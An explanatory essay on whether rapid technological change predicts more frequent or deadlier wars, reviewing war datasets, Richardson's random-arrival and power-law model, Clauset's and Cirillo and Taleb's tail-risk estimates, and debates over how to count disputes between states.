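# Does rapid technological change predict more frequent or deadlier wars?

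## What the question asks and how wars are counted

Many historians, strategists and forecasters hold that rapid technological change makes war more likely or more destructive. They usually cite the gunpowder and printing presses that came before Europe's wars of religion, and the steel, chemicals and mass production that came before the First World War. The National Intelligence Council's *International*, part of a 2021 forecast for the US government, expected the risk of war between states to rise over two decades "because of advances in technology", along with a wider range of targets, harder deterrence and weaker treaties. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that if machines sped up all invention, including weapons, some of the conditions that now keep the peace would change and the risk of nuclear war would increase. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats it as an open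 question whether faster military AI would make war more likely between great powers, the few strongest states of their time.

Such statements combine several ideas. A companion to the 2021 forecast, the National Intelligence Council's *The Future of the Battlefield*, predicts that wars will mostly start for the old reasons (resources, economic disparities, ideology, the pursuit of power) while new technology changes how armies fight them. Similarly, the economic historian Joel Mokyr said in an interview for Axios' *Scholar* (2018) that the industrial advances of 1871 to 1914 amplified and prolonged the First World War but did not cause it. Someone can accept both views and still deny that inventive periods have more wars.

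The general claim therefore splits into three testable claims. The frequency claim is that more wars begin per year when technology changes fast. The severity claim is that the typical war kills more people. The extreme-war claim is that typical wars stay much the same, but an enormous one becomes more likely. More frequent wars would show up in a count of wars within a few decades, and more severe ones in the median death toll per war. A higher chance of an extreme war could leave both figures, and the average death toll over many decades, unchanged until such a war occurred.

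All three also need a measure of how fast technology is changing, and patents and productivity figures are common stand-ins. Measuring war is difficult, so it comes first.

### Onset, severity and intensity

A war's onset is its start, and the onset rate is the number of wars that start per year. An eight-year war counts as one onset but is included in the number of ongoing wars in every year it lasts. One reason to prefer onsets for some purposes is that governments often have more control over whether a war starts than over how long it lasts or how far it escalates, according to Our World in Data's *How different measures capture how common and deadly conflicts are* (2023).

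Severity is the number of battle deaths in a war, and intensity is that number relative to population. The political scientist Goldstein reports both for great power wars since 1495 in *Data Analysis 3*. Wars of similar severity can differ widely in intensity. The last phase of the Thirty Years' War killed about 1.15 million great power soldiers and the Korean War about 955,000, but their intensities were 12,933 and 6,821 deaths per million Europeans. (Goldstein uses the population of Europe even for the Korean War.) The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) uses "intensity" differently, to mark whether a conflict reached 1,000 deaths in a calendar year.

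Scholars sort wars by who fights whom. In an interstate war, recognized states fight each other. In a civil or intrastate war, the fighting takes place inside one state, usually between its government and rebels. The Correlates of War project, the standard source on wars since 1816, has two further types, which Sarkees defines in *The COW Typology of War*. In an extra-state war, a state fights a non-state opponent beyond its borders. This type covers most colonial conquest. In a non-state war, no recognized state is a main party.

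Datasets define battle deaths differently. Correlates of War leaves out civilians but includes soldiers who died of wounds or of disease in the war zone, because most records do not separate these from deaths in action. Project Mars, a newer dataset by the political scientist Jason Lyall, counts only soldiers killed in battle. UCDP includes civilians killed by the fighting, for instance in crossfire or bombardment, but excludes deaths from disease and hunger. Sarkees acknowledges that two sources on the same war can differ by a factor of two or three and that governments have reasons to shrink or inflate their losses. Where only casualties are known, Correlates of War assumes three wounded for every soldier killed, so a campaign with 4,000 casualties is recorded as having 1,000 deaths, the minimum to qualify as a war.

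Errors of that size affect measures of severity less than they affect the count of small wars. The wars on the interstate list range from 1,000 deaths to more than 16 million, so these errors are small compared with the full range. For a small war, however, a modest correction to the death toll can determine whether it is included in the data.

### Four lists of wars

Most of the statistical argument rests on four datasets.

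| Dataset | Period | What qualifies | Number of wars | Whose deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War, interstate list | 1823–2003 | Recognized states on both sides, at least 1,000 battle deaths | 95 | Soldiers, including deaths from wounds and disease |
| Project Mars | 1800–2011 | Conventional armies, whether or not they belong to recognized states, at least 500 battle deaths | 252 | Soldiers killed in battle |
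| Jack Levy's great power wars | 1495–1975 | A great power on at least one side | 119, of which 64 between great powers | Soldiers of the great powers only |
| UCDP | Every year since 1946 | A government on at least one side, at least 25 deaths in a year; a "war" from 1,000 | New count each year | Soldiers and civilians killed in the fighting |

The first row gives the dates of the first and last wars in the version of the list that *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyzes. The project's own coverage starts in 1816. The low threshold in the last row greatly raises the count. In 2025, 65 conflicts involving a state met it, but only 13 of them were wars, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* figures.

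Levy's list goes back furthest, but its severity figures count only the great powers' own dead. For the Vietnam War, it gives a figure of 56,000, counting American losses but no Vietnamese deaths. The figures are useful for studying rivalry among the strongest states, but they are a poor guide to how destructive wars became for everyone else.

The most consequential bias is in the Correlates of War list of interstate wars. For the period before 1919, the project counts a country outside Europe as a state only if France and Britain recognized it diplomatically, as Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths* explains. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, reports that the list has no interstate wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, although European armies were conquering territory in both regions. The list shows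 China in no interstate war until 1884, long after the Opium Wars.

The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China, shows how much the choice of list matters. Historians put its total deaths in the tens of millions. It is missing from the interstate list but appears in the project's intrastate list with about a quarter of a million battle deaths, and in Project Mars with roughly 100,000. An analyst who uses only the interstate list will therefore miss one of the nineteenth century's deadliest conflicts, and one who uses Project Mars will count it as a large war but far smaller than the world wars, even though both apply their list's rules correctly.

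The Correlates of War project lists colonial wars separately, and the length of that list has depended on whose deaths counted. The older rule required the colonizing state itself to lose 1,000 soldiers a year, so a campaign that killed 300 Europeans and 10,000 Africans did not qualify. The project later began to include the other side's dead. Partly for that reason, and partly because historians supplied new cases, the list grew from 51 wars to 163, according to the project's *Extra-State Wars Codebook* (2023). Researchers who study interstate war usually leave this list aside. Gleditsch (2004), in *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002*, tried to address this omission by counting more states as independent and adding the wars that then qualified.

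These omissions reverse the long-run trend. In the interstate list, wars began half as often in the nineteenth century as in either the first half of the twentieth century or the period after 1950. In Project Mars, Spagat and colleagues found that the nineteenth-century onset rate was nearly double the rate after 1950 and well above the rate from 1900 to 1950. The choice of list therefore determines whether wars appear to have become more or less common as technology advanced from the steam, railways and telegraph of the nineteenth century to the more powerful technology that followed.

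Spagat and colleagues prefer Project Mars, which favors their argument that war has declined. Their criticisms of the older list still hold, since anyone can check which wars are missing. Project Mars also has gaps. It covers conventional wars, with distinct armies and clear front lines, and leaves out purely guerrilla conflicts. It begins in 1800, so it includes the Napoleonic Wars but misses most of the French Revolutionary Wars. Any trend line depends somewhat on whether it starts just before or just after a very deadly war.

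Technology also affects the death counts used to measure war. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, whose work Spagat and colleagues discuss, argues that better military medicine has turned many would-be deaths into injuries. The same battle now kills fewer people, so some wars may fall below the 1,000-death threshold and not be counted. Spagat and colleagues accept this effect, at least for rich countries, but regard lives saved by medicine as part of a real decline. The effect is a bigger problem for the claim that rapid technological change predicts deadlier wars, because weapons and surgery can improve in the same period and a death count shows only the net result.

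### Random arrival, giant wars and fixed rules

Wars come in clusters and lulls. Before attributing a cluster to an invention, researchers need to know how much clustering chance alone would produce. The usual baseline is a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a constant average rate. Suppose wars begin at an average of one every two years, close to the interstate list's average of one every 1.91 years. In a typical century, about 61 years would then see no new war, 30 would see one, and nine would see two or more. The chance that at least one war begins in the coming year is always 39 percent, no matter how long ago the last one started. The chance of five years without a new war, starting from any given date, is about 8 percent, even if nothing has made war less likely.

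War sizes look more like a power law than a bell curve. Very large events are rare in a power law, but far more common than in a bell curve such as that of human heights, where nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Under a power law, the probability of a war with $x$ deaths is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, where a larger exponent $\alpha$ makes large wars rarer. With an exponent of 1.5, out of 100 wars with at least 10,000 deaths each, about 32 would pass 100,000 deaths, ten would pass a million and three would pass ten million. Each tenfold increase in the threshold excludes about two thirds of the remaining wars.

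Clauset shows how strange this is by imagining that American heights followed a power law with the real average of about 1.7 meters. Some 180 million people would stand 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as an adult male giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring people in random order would record short person after short person, until one giant sharply raised the average. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme events make up most of the total. For exponents below 2, the mathematical average is infinite, so the average of a real sample never settles on a stable value, however long the record.

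This is why the extreme-war claim is hard to test. If the exponent in the example fell from 1.5 to 1.4, wars above ten million deaths would double from three in a hundred to six, while wars above 100,000 deaths would rise only from 32 to 40. The interstate list has 95 wars of all sizes in 181 years, so doubling the frequency of the largest wars could add just one or two to the list.

A process is stationary if its rules do not change over time, even though its results fluctuate. Rolling a fair die is a stationary process. Twelve rolls in a row will contain no six about one time in nine, so that result is weak evidence that the die has changed. If someone files down one face, the odds shift, and statisticians call the moment of filing a change point. If any of the three claims about technology is true, the process that produces wars is not stationary. Under the frequency claim, the arrival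 rate of wars rises when invention speeds up; under the severity claim, the ordinary war gets larger; under the extreme-war claim, the exponent falls and the tail gets fatter. A quiet or violent stretch of history supports one of these claims only if fixed rules would rarely have produced it.

### Dividing by people or by pairs of states

Many researchers adjust for the growth in the number of people and states since 1816, a step known as normalization. This is reasonable because more states mean more opportunities for war and more people mean more potential victims. But each adjustment also relies on a theory of how wars come about.

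One way to measure how often wars occur is to divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of states. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs, and 200 states make 19,900. If two wars break out in a year in each case, the rate per pair is 94 percent lower with 200 states. Clauset objects that this method treats each pair as an independent source of war, as likely to fight as any other, which considerable evidence contradicts. Most pairs of states are in no position to fight each other. When new states enter the system, the rate per pair can fall steeply even if as many wars break out as before.

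Adjusting for population also changes how deadly a war appears. A war that kills one million soldiers kills 100 per 100,000 people in a world of one billion, but 12.5 per 100,000 in a world of eight billion. Clauset argues that using this rate to measure the forces behind war assumes that doubling Canada's population would proportionally increase the violence of a war in Yemen. Spagat and colleagues defend the rate for a different purpose, comparing it to the murder rate. In 2018, India had more than twelve times as many murders as El Salvador, but its murder rate was less than a sixteenth as high, and both facts are useful. Dividing deaths by population is right for approximating the risk to a randomly chosen person.

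Per-capita rates can also distort the effect of technology on war. Advances in farming, sanitation and medicine helped populations grow, so an inventive century can look more peaceful per head simply because more people were alive. Raw numbers of wars and deaths avoid this problem, which makes them the better starting point for asking whether invention changes the process that produces wars.

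## The model in which wars arrive at random and a few are enormous

The idea that wars arrive at random, and that a few are far deadlier than the rest, comes from the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson. In the 1940s he studied the wars of 1820 to 1945 and claimed that new wars begin at a constant average rate, as in a Poisson process, no matter how many have begun recently, and that their death tolls follow a power law. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains that under a power law there is no statistical break between catastrophic wars and ordinary ones, because a single formula gives the likelihood of both.

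Richardson's model has no term for technology. It assumes that the rate at which wars begin and the exponent that describes the distribution of their sizes stay the same from the musket to the atomic bomb. Anyone who thinks that invention brings war therefore has to show that the record of wars departs from the model.

### How well the modern record fits

Clauset tested both claims on the 95 wars in the Correlates of War interstate list, which adds almost 60 years to Richardson's data. The gaps between onsets range from 0 to 18 years and average 1.91. If wars start at a constant rate, gaps of any given length should be a fixed fraction as common as gaps one year shorter, and in the best fit that fraction is about 0.65. For size, the best fit is a power law with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07, which covers only the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths.

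To test each fit, Clauset generated many artificial records from the fitted curve and counted how many strayed from it at least as far as the real record does. The share was 78 percent for the sizes of wars and 13 percent for their timing. Statisticians usually reject a model when this figure falls below 5 or 10 percent, so both fits pass, though timing passes by a much smaller margin.

Passing this test is weak evidence that wars begin at a constant rate. The test compares the lengths of the gaps with a curve and ignores their order, so the result would be the same if all the short gaps came in one century and all the long ones in another. Gaps pooled from two periods, one with twice the onset rate of the other, look much like gaps from a single intermediate rate. The interstate list contains such a difference, since wars on it began half as often in the nineteenth century as in the first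 half of the twentieth.

Wars can arrive at random worldwide and still have causes, including old grudges. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) confirms that the gaps between interstate conflicts anywhere in the world are distributed roughly as Richardson expected. Within a single pair of states, however, the gaps follow a power law, with many quick repeats and a few very long intervals of peace. Combining many pairs can produce a global series that looks random even if each pair's conflicts depend on its past ones.

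Below 7,061 deaths, the distribution of war sizes departs from the power law, and Clauset suggests that small and large wars may arise from different processes. The threshold comes from an algorithm, which statisticians at the University of Oslo note is one of several that would have been suitable. Other curves are also plausible above the threshold, including the lognormal, which fits these wars about as well as the power law. The lognormal falls faster at the largest sizes and has a finite average. The two curves are hard to tell apart within the range of recorded wars, but they differ greatly for wars larger than any on record.

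Neither of Richardson's claims explains how a war becomes enormous. It could be intense from the start, last a long time, or grow more intense as it goes on. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities using data on how the fighting rose and fell within civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. They found that escalation plays a fundamental role in producing large wars. A technology that made escalation more likely could therefore make enormous wars more common even if the total number of wars stayed the same.

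### Why the average never settles

Above the threshold, the fitted chance that a war reaches at least $x$ deaths is

$$\left(\frac{x}{7061}\right)^{-0.53}$$

The exponent here is 0.53 instead of 1.53 because the formula gives the chance of passing a size, not of landing on it. Each tenfold step up in size makes wars about 3.4 times rarer but ten times deadlier. In the long run, wars that kill between ten and a hundred million people would therefore account for about three times as many deaths as wars that kill between one and ten million. The next class up would account for three times as many again. For any exponent $\alpha$ below 2 the total grows without limit, since

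$$\int x \cdot x^{-\alpha}\,dx \;\propto\; x^{2-\alpha}$$

keeps rising as $x$ does.

In a real record, the average therefore tends to rise as larger wars enter it. With an exponent of 1.53, doubling the number of recorded wars typically raises the average by about 85 percent. If war sizes followed a bell curve, doubling the number would leave the average about the same and make the estimate more precise. So comparing the average war before and after an invention is nearly worthless, because the result depends on whether the biggest war came before or after the invention.

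### The chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War

The fitted numbers are enough for a rough forecast. At one new interstate war every 1.91 years, a century brings about 52. If the past proportion holds (51 in 95), about 28 of them pass 7,061 deaths. The chance that one of those 28 reaches the 16,634,907 battle deaths recorded for the Second World War is

$$\left(\frac{16{,}634{,}907}{7{,}061}\right)^{-0.53} \approx 0.016$$

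or about one in 61. Multiplying by 28 gives an expected 0.46 such wars per century, and the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-0.46}$, or 37 percent.

Clauset reports 43 percent rather than 37 because his estimate accounts for uncertainty about the exponent. He makes many alternative lists by drawing wars at random from the real list, putting each one back after drawing it, then fits the model to each list and averages the results. The fitted exponents scatter around 1.53. An exponent of 1.46, one standard error lower, raises the chance from 37 to 55 percent, while an exponent of 1.60 lowers it by less, to 23 percent, so averaging raises the figure.

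Either number is much less certain than it looks. The range within two standard errors runs from 14 to 74 percent. The formula also extends to wars larger than any observed, giving a 16 percent chance per century of a war with 100 million battle deaths, six times as many as in the largest war on the list. It assumes that wars in the next century will follow the same pattern as those in the last two.

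Large wars can also cluster by chance under fixed rules. Ten wars that began between 1914 and 1939 rank in the deadliest quarter of the list (at least 26,625 battle deaths each). Clauset kept the real onset dates, assigned each war a size drawn at random from the list, and found a cluster at least this dense in about 11 percent of simulated histories. Steel, chemicals and mass production may explain the era of the world wars, but chance alone could also have produced that many large wars. The scarcity of large wars since 1945 is also consistent with fixed rules.

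### Two thousand years of conflicts

One way to learn more about giant wars is to look further back. The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb did this to challenge the psychologist Steven Pinker's thesis that violence has declined. Their 2015 paper, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, covers 565 conflicts, from Boudicca's revolt against Rome in 60–61 AD to the war against the Islamic State. Each killed more than 3,000 people, counting both soldiers and civilians. The list also includes some mass killings by governments, such as those under Stalin and Mao. The median death toll is 40,000, but the average is about 1.07 million.

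They first rescale each death toll to the 2015 world population, dividing the deaths by the world population at the time and multiplying by 7.2 billion. This raises the toll of the Second World War from 73 million, their middle estimate, to about 228 million. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed an estimated 13 million people when the world population was 240 million, so its rescaled toll is higher, at about 390 million.

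The next step removes the upper bound. A tail this fat implies an infinite average, but no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale so that the bound moves off to infinity:

$$\varphi(Y) = L - H \log\left(\frac{H - Y}{H - L}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is the rescaled death toll, $L$ the smallest toll under study and $H$ the world population. The formula barely changes the toll of any war of a familiar size, turning 228 million deaths into about 232 million. The rescaled toll would be 5 billion for a war that killed half of humanity (3.6 billion people), 16.6 billion for one that killed 90 percent, and infinite for one that killed everyone.

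Without an upper bound, extreme value theory applies. This branch of statistics rests on a theorem that, for many kinds of data, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The distribution's shape parameter $\xi$ measures how fat the tail is, and a value above 1 means an infinite average. For conflicts with at least 145,000 rescaled deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimate $\xi$ at 1.59, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of $1 + 1/\xi$, or about 1.63. This is fairly close to Clauset's 1.53, even though the two lists differ in period, the kinds of conflict they include and whose deaths they count. The result is similar without rescaling.

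Cirillo and Taleb then undo the stretching, which turns the infinite average into a finite one. They call it the "shadow mean" because it cannot be read directly from the record. For conflicts with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths, the shadow mean is 36.9 million and the sample mean is 17.7 million. The ratio of the shadow mean to the sample mean falls from 2.9 at a threshold of 50,000 to about 1.7 at one million, and they summarize it as at least 1.5. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in the blog post *No peace in our time?*, gave it as three or more.

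They resampled the data to test whether errors in it could produce these results. They drew each death toll at random from between historians' lowest and highest estimates, which left the shape parameter $\xi$ almost unchanged. They also deleted up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and $\xi$ stayed above 1 in more than 99 percent of the trials. It fell below 1 only when the deletions removed mostly enormous wars such as the two world wars. In another 100,000 samples, drawn with replacement, $\xi$ was 1 or lower less than 0.5 percent of the time.

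Finally, they measured the waits between large conflicts. The table gives, in years, the average wait and how far individual waits were from it on average.

| Deaths of at least | Average wait, actual deaths | Average deviation | Average wait, rescaled deaths | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 24 | 35 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 million | 34 | 48 | 13 | 21 |
| 2 million | 56 | 73 | 20 | 29 |
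| 5 million | 93 | 114 | 35 | 47 |
| 10 million | 133 | 137 | 52 | 64 |
| 20 million | 247 | 261 | 73 | 86 |
| 50 million | 346 | 326 | 104 | 114 |

Cirillo and Taleb argue from these figures that sixty years without a conflict that kills five million people is weak evidence that such conflicts have become less likely. If they arrive at random every 93 years on average, about half of the waits between them will last at least sixty years. With rescaled deaths, the average wait is 35 years and about 18 percent of waits will last that long, so a sixty-year gap is less common but still far from proof of change.

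### Old records and an arbitrary formula

The resampling protects well against random errors, but errors in ancient history are unlikely to be random. The death toll estimate for the An Lushan rebellion depends on a fall in the Chinese tax census, which may partly reflect a loss of tax collectors, and Cirillo and Taleb accept that the true toll could be ten times lower. Missing conflicts are a bigger problem. Of the 565 conflicts on the list, 504 date from after 1500 and only 61 from the previous fifteen centuries. Deleting conflicts at random from the whole list doesn't test the effect of losing mostly early ones.

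The table of waiting times shows traces of this. In a Poisson process, the average deviation would be about 74 percent of the average wait. In the table it is larger than the average wait in every case but one, so the conflicts bunch together far more than they would at a constant rate. Thin early records are the most likely reason, and Cirillo and Taleb use only the period since 1500 when they test for a constant rate. But the table's averages still include the early waits, which probably make large conflicts look rarer than they were.

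Historians also decide what counts as one conflict. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a companion paper for a Nobel symposium, Cirillo and Taleb point out that Pinker treats the Mongol invasions as a single event lasting more than 125 years, while other historians divide them into 12 to 55 conflicts. They add that a Mongolian historian might lump everything from the Franco-Prussian War to the Second World War into one Western war. Such lumping is more common for the distant past, so it makes old wars look larger. In the companion paper, Cirillo and Taleb split any conflict longer than 25 years, though they had considered the same rule in the original paper and called the number arbitrary.

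Rescaling also makes old wars look larger, and it assumes that any war in history, whatever the technology of its time, could have killed all of humanity. But Cirillo and Taleb remark that a war in ancient Italy could not have affected people in Australia, whereas people now have the means to kill everyone. If so, technology has raised the share of humanity that one war could kill, and a single tail fitted to both eras averages over the change that the extreme-war claim is about.

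The stretching formula has drawn the most technical criticism. Cirillo and Taleb used it again in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), and Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables*, objected that nothing justifies this formula over countless others. All of them would fit the data, because they differ only at sizes larger than any observed, but they give very different averages. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, which have almost the same tail as wars, Corral computed an average of 25.7 million deaths using Cirillo and Taleb's formula, 17.9 million if the power law simply stops at the world population, and as little as 2.6 million under another choice. That lowest figure would not suit wars, since the rescaled list includes a conflict with more than a billion deaths. The simple cutoff would lower the shadow mean for wars from about twice the sample mean to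 about one and a half times.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, presented smoothness as the advantage of their formula over a simple cutoff, because it allows the use of extreme value theory. Corral found that the formula piles up probability just below the upper bound, on events that kill nearly everyone. The same happens with wars. With Cirillo and Taleb's published parameters, hypothetical wars that kill more than half of humanity contribute over a third of the shadow mean. Corral concludes that calculating such averages is pointless and that other measures of risk are better. The shadow mean is one possible value among many, but this criticism does not affect the estimate of the tail's fatness, which does not depend on the formula.

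### Failing to find a trend and showing there is none

For the period since 1500, Cirillo and Taleb find that the gaps between large conflicts look like those of a Poisson process with a constant rate, and that a statistical test does not reject equal chances of conflict in equal periods. They sometimes conclude only that the data neither support nor refute a structural change in violence, and sometimes that humanity "has shown to be as violent as usual" and that there is "no scientific basis for narratives about change in risk". Their own evidence casts doubt even on the constant rate. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* includes a chart of the number of conflicts in each twenty-year period since 1500, and its caption describes the number as clearly increasing. They suspect that better records explain the rise. They may be right, but in that case better records could also be hiding a real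 decrease.

The economist Michael Spagat attacked the bolder reading in *Pinker versus Taleb* (2017), arguing that Cirillo and Taleb assume there is no trend, fail to reject that assumption and then treat it as established. He compared this to tossing a coin 550 times. Suppose the first 500 tosses give 250 heads, then the coin gets bent and the last 50 give 35. A test of all 550 tosses would miss the change, because a fair coin would land at least this far from an even split about 40 percent of the time. A test of the last 50 alone would detect it, because a fair coin would give a result this uneven less than 1 percent of the time. Spagat concluded that finding out whether the risk of war changed in 1945 requires comparing the periods before and after it. He also complained that Cirillo and Taleb refused to share their data, so nobody else could make that comparison with their list.

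Taleb addressed the postwar period in a separate note responding to political scientists, *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*. He fitted a straight line to the rescaled death tolls of successive conflicts, starting with the Second World War, and found that it falls by about 156,000 deaths per conflict. He then simulated 100,000 histories that all begin with a war the size of the Second World War and continue under fixed rules. The slopes in these simulations varied so widely that the real slope was less than a third of a standard deviation from the expected value, well within random variation.

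This shows that the downward line is not proof of a decline, but it is only weak evidence that nothing changed. The test has almost no statistical power, so it cannot rule out a partial improvement. The real line covers about 206 conflicts. Even if every conflict after the Second World War had killed nobody, the line would have fallen by only about 32,000 deaths per conflict, which would still have counted as noise under Taleb's test.

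Cirillo and Taleb make a good general point that, with fat tails, it takes much more data to establish a fall in risk than a rise, because one enormous war is strong evidence of danger while decades of quiet are only weak evidence of safety. Spagat does not dispute that a quiet period could be luck. He separates the amount of violence, which fell after 1945, from the risk of violence, which may or may not have fallen, and thinks that evidence other than dates and death tolls should help to decide whether it did.

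### Why the record could look stationary

Since 1823, the world's population, the number of states, trade, communication, public health, technology and the methods of war have changed enormously. Yet the number and size of interstate wars still fit a model in which the chance of a war and the distribution of war sizes stay constant. Clauset calls this a "profound mystery" and doesn't consider any explanation established.

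Part of the answer may be that 95 wars are too few to reveal a change. Clauset acknowledges that the small sample weakens every test, and claims only that any change in the rules since 1945 cannot have been dramatic. But a change in the exponent too small to detect could still greatly alter the risk of an enormous war. With 51 wars in the tail, the exponent's standard error is 0.07. Splitting the list in half raises it to about 0.1 for each half, so a difference of 0.14 between the halves could easily go undetected. In the worked example above, a rise of 0.14 would cut the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War from 37 to 14 percent per century, and a fall of 0.14 would double it to 74 percent. Civil wars are about three times as numerous, so adding them would make the sample much larger, but Clauset leaves them out because they have different causes and fewer of them become very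 large.

Clauset's first possible explanation is that opposite trends conceal a real change. Many measures of violence point to a decline, while others, such as military disputes short of war and terrorist attacks, seem to be rising. These trends might be connected. For example, trade between countries can make war less likely, but globalization can also provoke nationalism, which makes war more likely. Clauset suggests that forces which promote peace in the short run may therefore encourage war later. The University of Colorado Boulder (2018) quotes a related idea from his work, that individuals and coalitions have a limited ability to alter the international system's long-run behavior because the system is spread out and changing.

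Clauset's second possible explanation is that different regions changed in opposite directions. After 1945, the mostly European powers that had fought the world wars stopped fighting one another, while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The global total might have stayed level by coincidence, or the peace in one region might have contributed to the wars in others. If this is correct, a new technology could prevent wars among the states that have it and cause them elsewhere, and neither effect would appear in a worldwide count.

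## How often states fight when they have the chance

The number of wars worldwide depends on how willing states are to fight and how many chances they have to do so. Those chances multiplied as the number of independent states grew from fewer than 50 in 1870 to more than 180 by 2000. A rising count of wars therefore doesn't show that states have become more willing to fight, and a flat count could mean they have become less willing.

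Technology could affect how often states fight when they have the chance, or whether they have the chance at all. Cheap missiles might lead a government into a war it would otherwise have avoided, while steamships or bombers might bring a distant country within reach for the first time.

### A steady rise in disputes

The economists Harrison and Wolf (2011), in *The Frequency of Wars*, found that the number of pairs of countries in conflict with each other rose by about 2 percent a year from 1870 to 2001, which compounds to a thirteenfold increase. They used the Correlates of War project's list of militarized disputes and counted those that involved a display of force, a use of force or war (levels 3 to 5 on the project's five-level scale), but not those that went no further than threats. On average, about eight pairs of countries a year had such a dispute between 1870 and 1913, compared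 with 38 between 1946 and 1990 and 46 between 1991 and 2001.

Conflict in one year makes conflict in the next more likely. After allowing for this, Harrison and Wolf estimate an underlying trend of about 1 percent a year. About half of each year's increase carries over into the next, so their equation implies long-run growth of 2 percent a year. No single country accounts for the trend. Leaving out every dispute that involved the United States barely changes it, and poor countries started as many disputes as rich ones.

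The number of possible pairs of states rose from around 1,000 to over 17,000 in the same period. Conflicts per pair fluctuated and tended to rise until about 1950, then fell back to the level of the 1870s or below. Since then, the total number of conflicts has kept growing only because there are more states. Harrison and Wolf don't regard this growth as a statistical illusion, because all countries share one planet, however many there are, and because the number of states is partly a result of war as well as a cause. The First World War broke up Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, and new states often fight over their borders.

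Their other explanation is that war has become easier to wage. Weapons now cause far more destruction for their price, and one plane with one atomic bomb can do what used to take fleets of bombers several years. Governments can also raise far more money. No sixteenth-century ruler could collect more than about 5 percent of national income, whereas Nazi Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union each spent 60 to 70 percent during the Second World War. Finally, long-distance trade lets a country fight its neighbors while buying food from elsewhere, as Britain did in both world wars.

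Only the point about weapons directly concerns military technology, although Harrison and Wolf attribute trade partly to transport and communications. They support the point about weapons with historical narrative, and their statistics include no measure of technology. The 2 percent trend therefore shows that recorded disputes multiplied, but not that cheaper weapons were the reason. Their argument is also about how cheap destruction has become, not how fast weapons are changing.

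### Fishing boats and world wars

Gleditsch and Pickering (2014) objected in *Wars are becoming less frequent* that most of these disputes are nothing like wars. Of the 1,553 disputes that reached level 4, the use of force, only 313 had any recorded deaths. One of the 1,553 began when Canada seized four American fishing boats in May 1997 and ended when the captains paid a fine. The list counts each world war as one dispute but includes 12 disputes over the Spratly Islands, which have about five square kilometers of land in the South China Sea.

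When Gleditsch and Pickering counted interstate wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, using a less Eurocentric list of states, the increase disappeared. A straight line fitted to the number of wars under way each year slopes slightly downward, but the slope is not statistically significant. A curve fits better. It rises until the second half of the nineteenth century, falls, reaches a smaller peak in the 1960s and then drops to its lowest level after the Cold War. They found no interstate wars from 2004 to 2010. Their title's claim that wars are becoming less frequent therefore fits recent decades better than the whole period.

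They also suspect that better news coverage explains much of the rise in disputes, since a minor incident in 1880 was less likely to leave a record than one in 1990. Harrison and Wolf (2012) replied to a draft of this criticism in *The Frequency of Wars*. They conceded that "conflict" or "dispute" would have been more precise than "war" but defended the trend. More than half of the level 4 disputes involved military action by both sides, and some of the bloodless ones, such as Germany's occupation of Czechoslovakia, were very serious. Counting by pairs also reflects the scale of the Second World War, which included about 155 pairs of enemies. The rise in uses of force and wars remains even when the years before 1914 are excluded.

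Harrison and Wolf's answer about missing records is weaker. Threats and displays of force made up a larger share of disputes in the late nineteenth century than in the 1990s, and they argue that the share should have been smaller if historians had overlooked minor incidents. But seizing a fishing boat counts as a use of force in the list. If many early seizures are missing, the early share of threats and displays would look larger, which is what they found.

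The exchange supports a rise in recorded disputes but not in wars. It also weakens the argument about cheap weapons. Gleditsch and Pickering point out that if weapons become cheaper for both sides, neither gains an advantage, so neither has a new reason to attack. Harrison and Wolf reply that they never proposed a simple link between the price of arms and the risk of war, and that more destructive weapons can increase the advantage of striking first.

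### Which states could have fought

In the same reply, Harrison and Wolf estimated that a new non-democratic state has a 43 percent chance of entering a dispute within a year. They assumed the same 0.3 percent chance of conflict with each of 187 other states, which is the kind of assumption Clauset objects to.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, tried to count only the pairs of countries that had a realistic opportunity to fight. He told Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* that he wanted to isolate the willingness to go to war, and that pairs such as Bolivia and Botswana should not count because events in one hardly matter to the other. His strictest rule at the time included only countries that shared a land border or were separated by no more than 150 miles of sea. He was correcting for a pattern described in *An End to War?*, from the university's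 Mershon Center, in which the raw number of uses of force stayed fairly level through the First World War and then climbed steadily as new countries appeared.

The Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?* (2013) reports no clear decline in states' willingness to fight. It attributes the decline in conflict mainly to states becoming less able to fight one another. The breakup of empires had left smaller and weaker countries, often too far apart to do each other much harm.

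For his book *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller replaced the fixed distance with one that grows as a state becomes stronger. He explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a major power can reach almost any country, while a weak state can reach only those nearby. He and a coauthor estimated these distances from past conflicts instead of choosing them in advance. Their measure captures actual conflicts considerably better than the older rules do.

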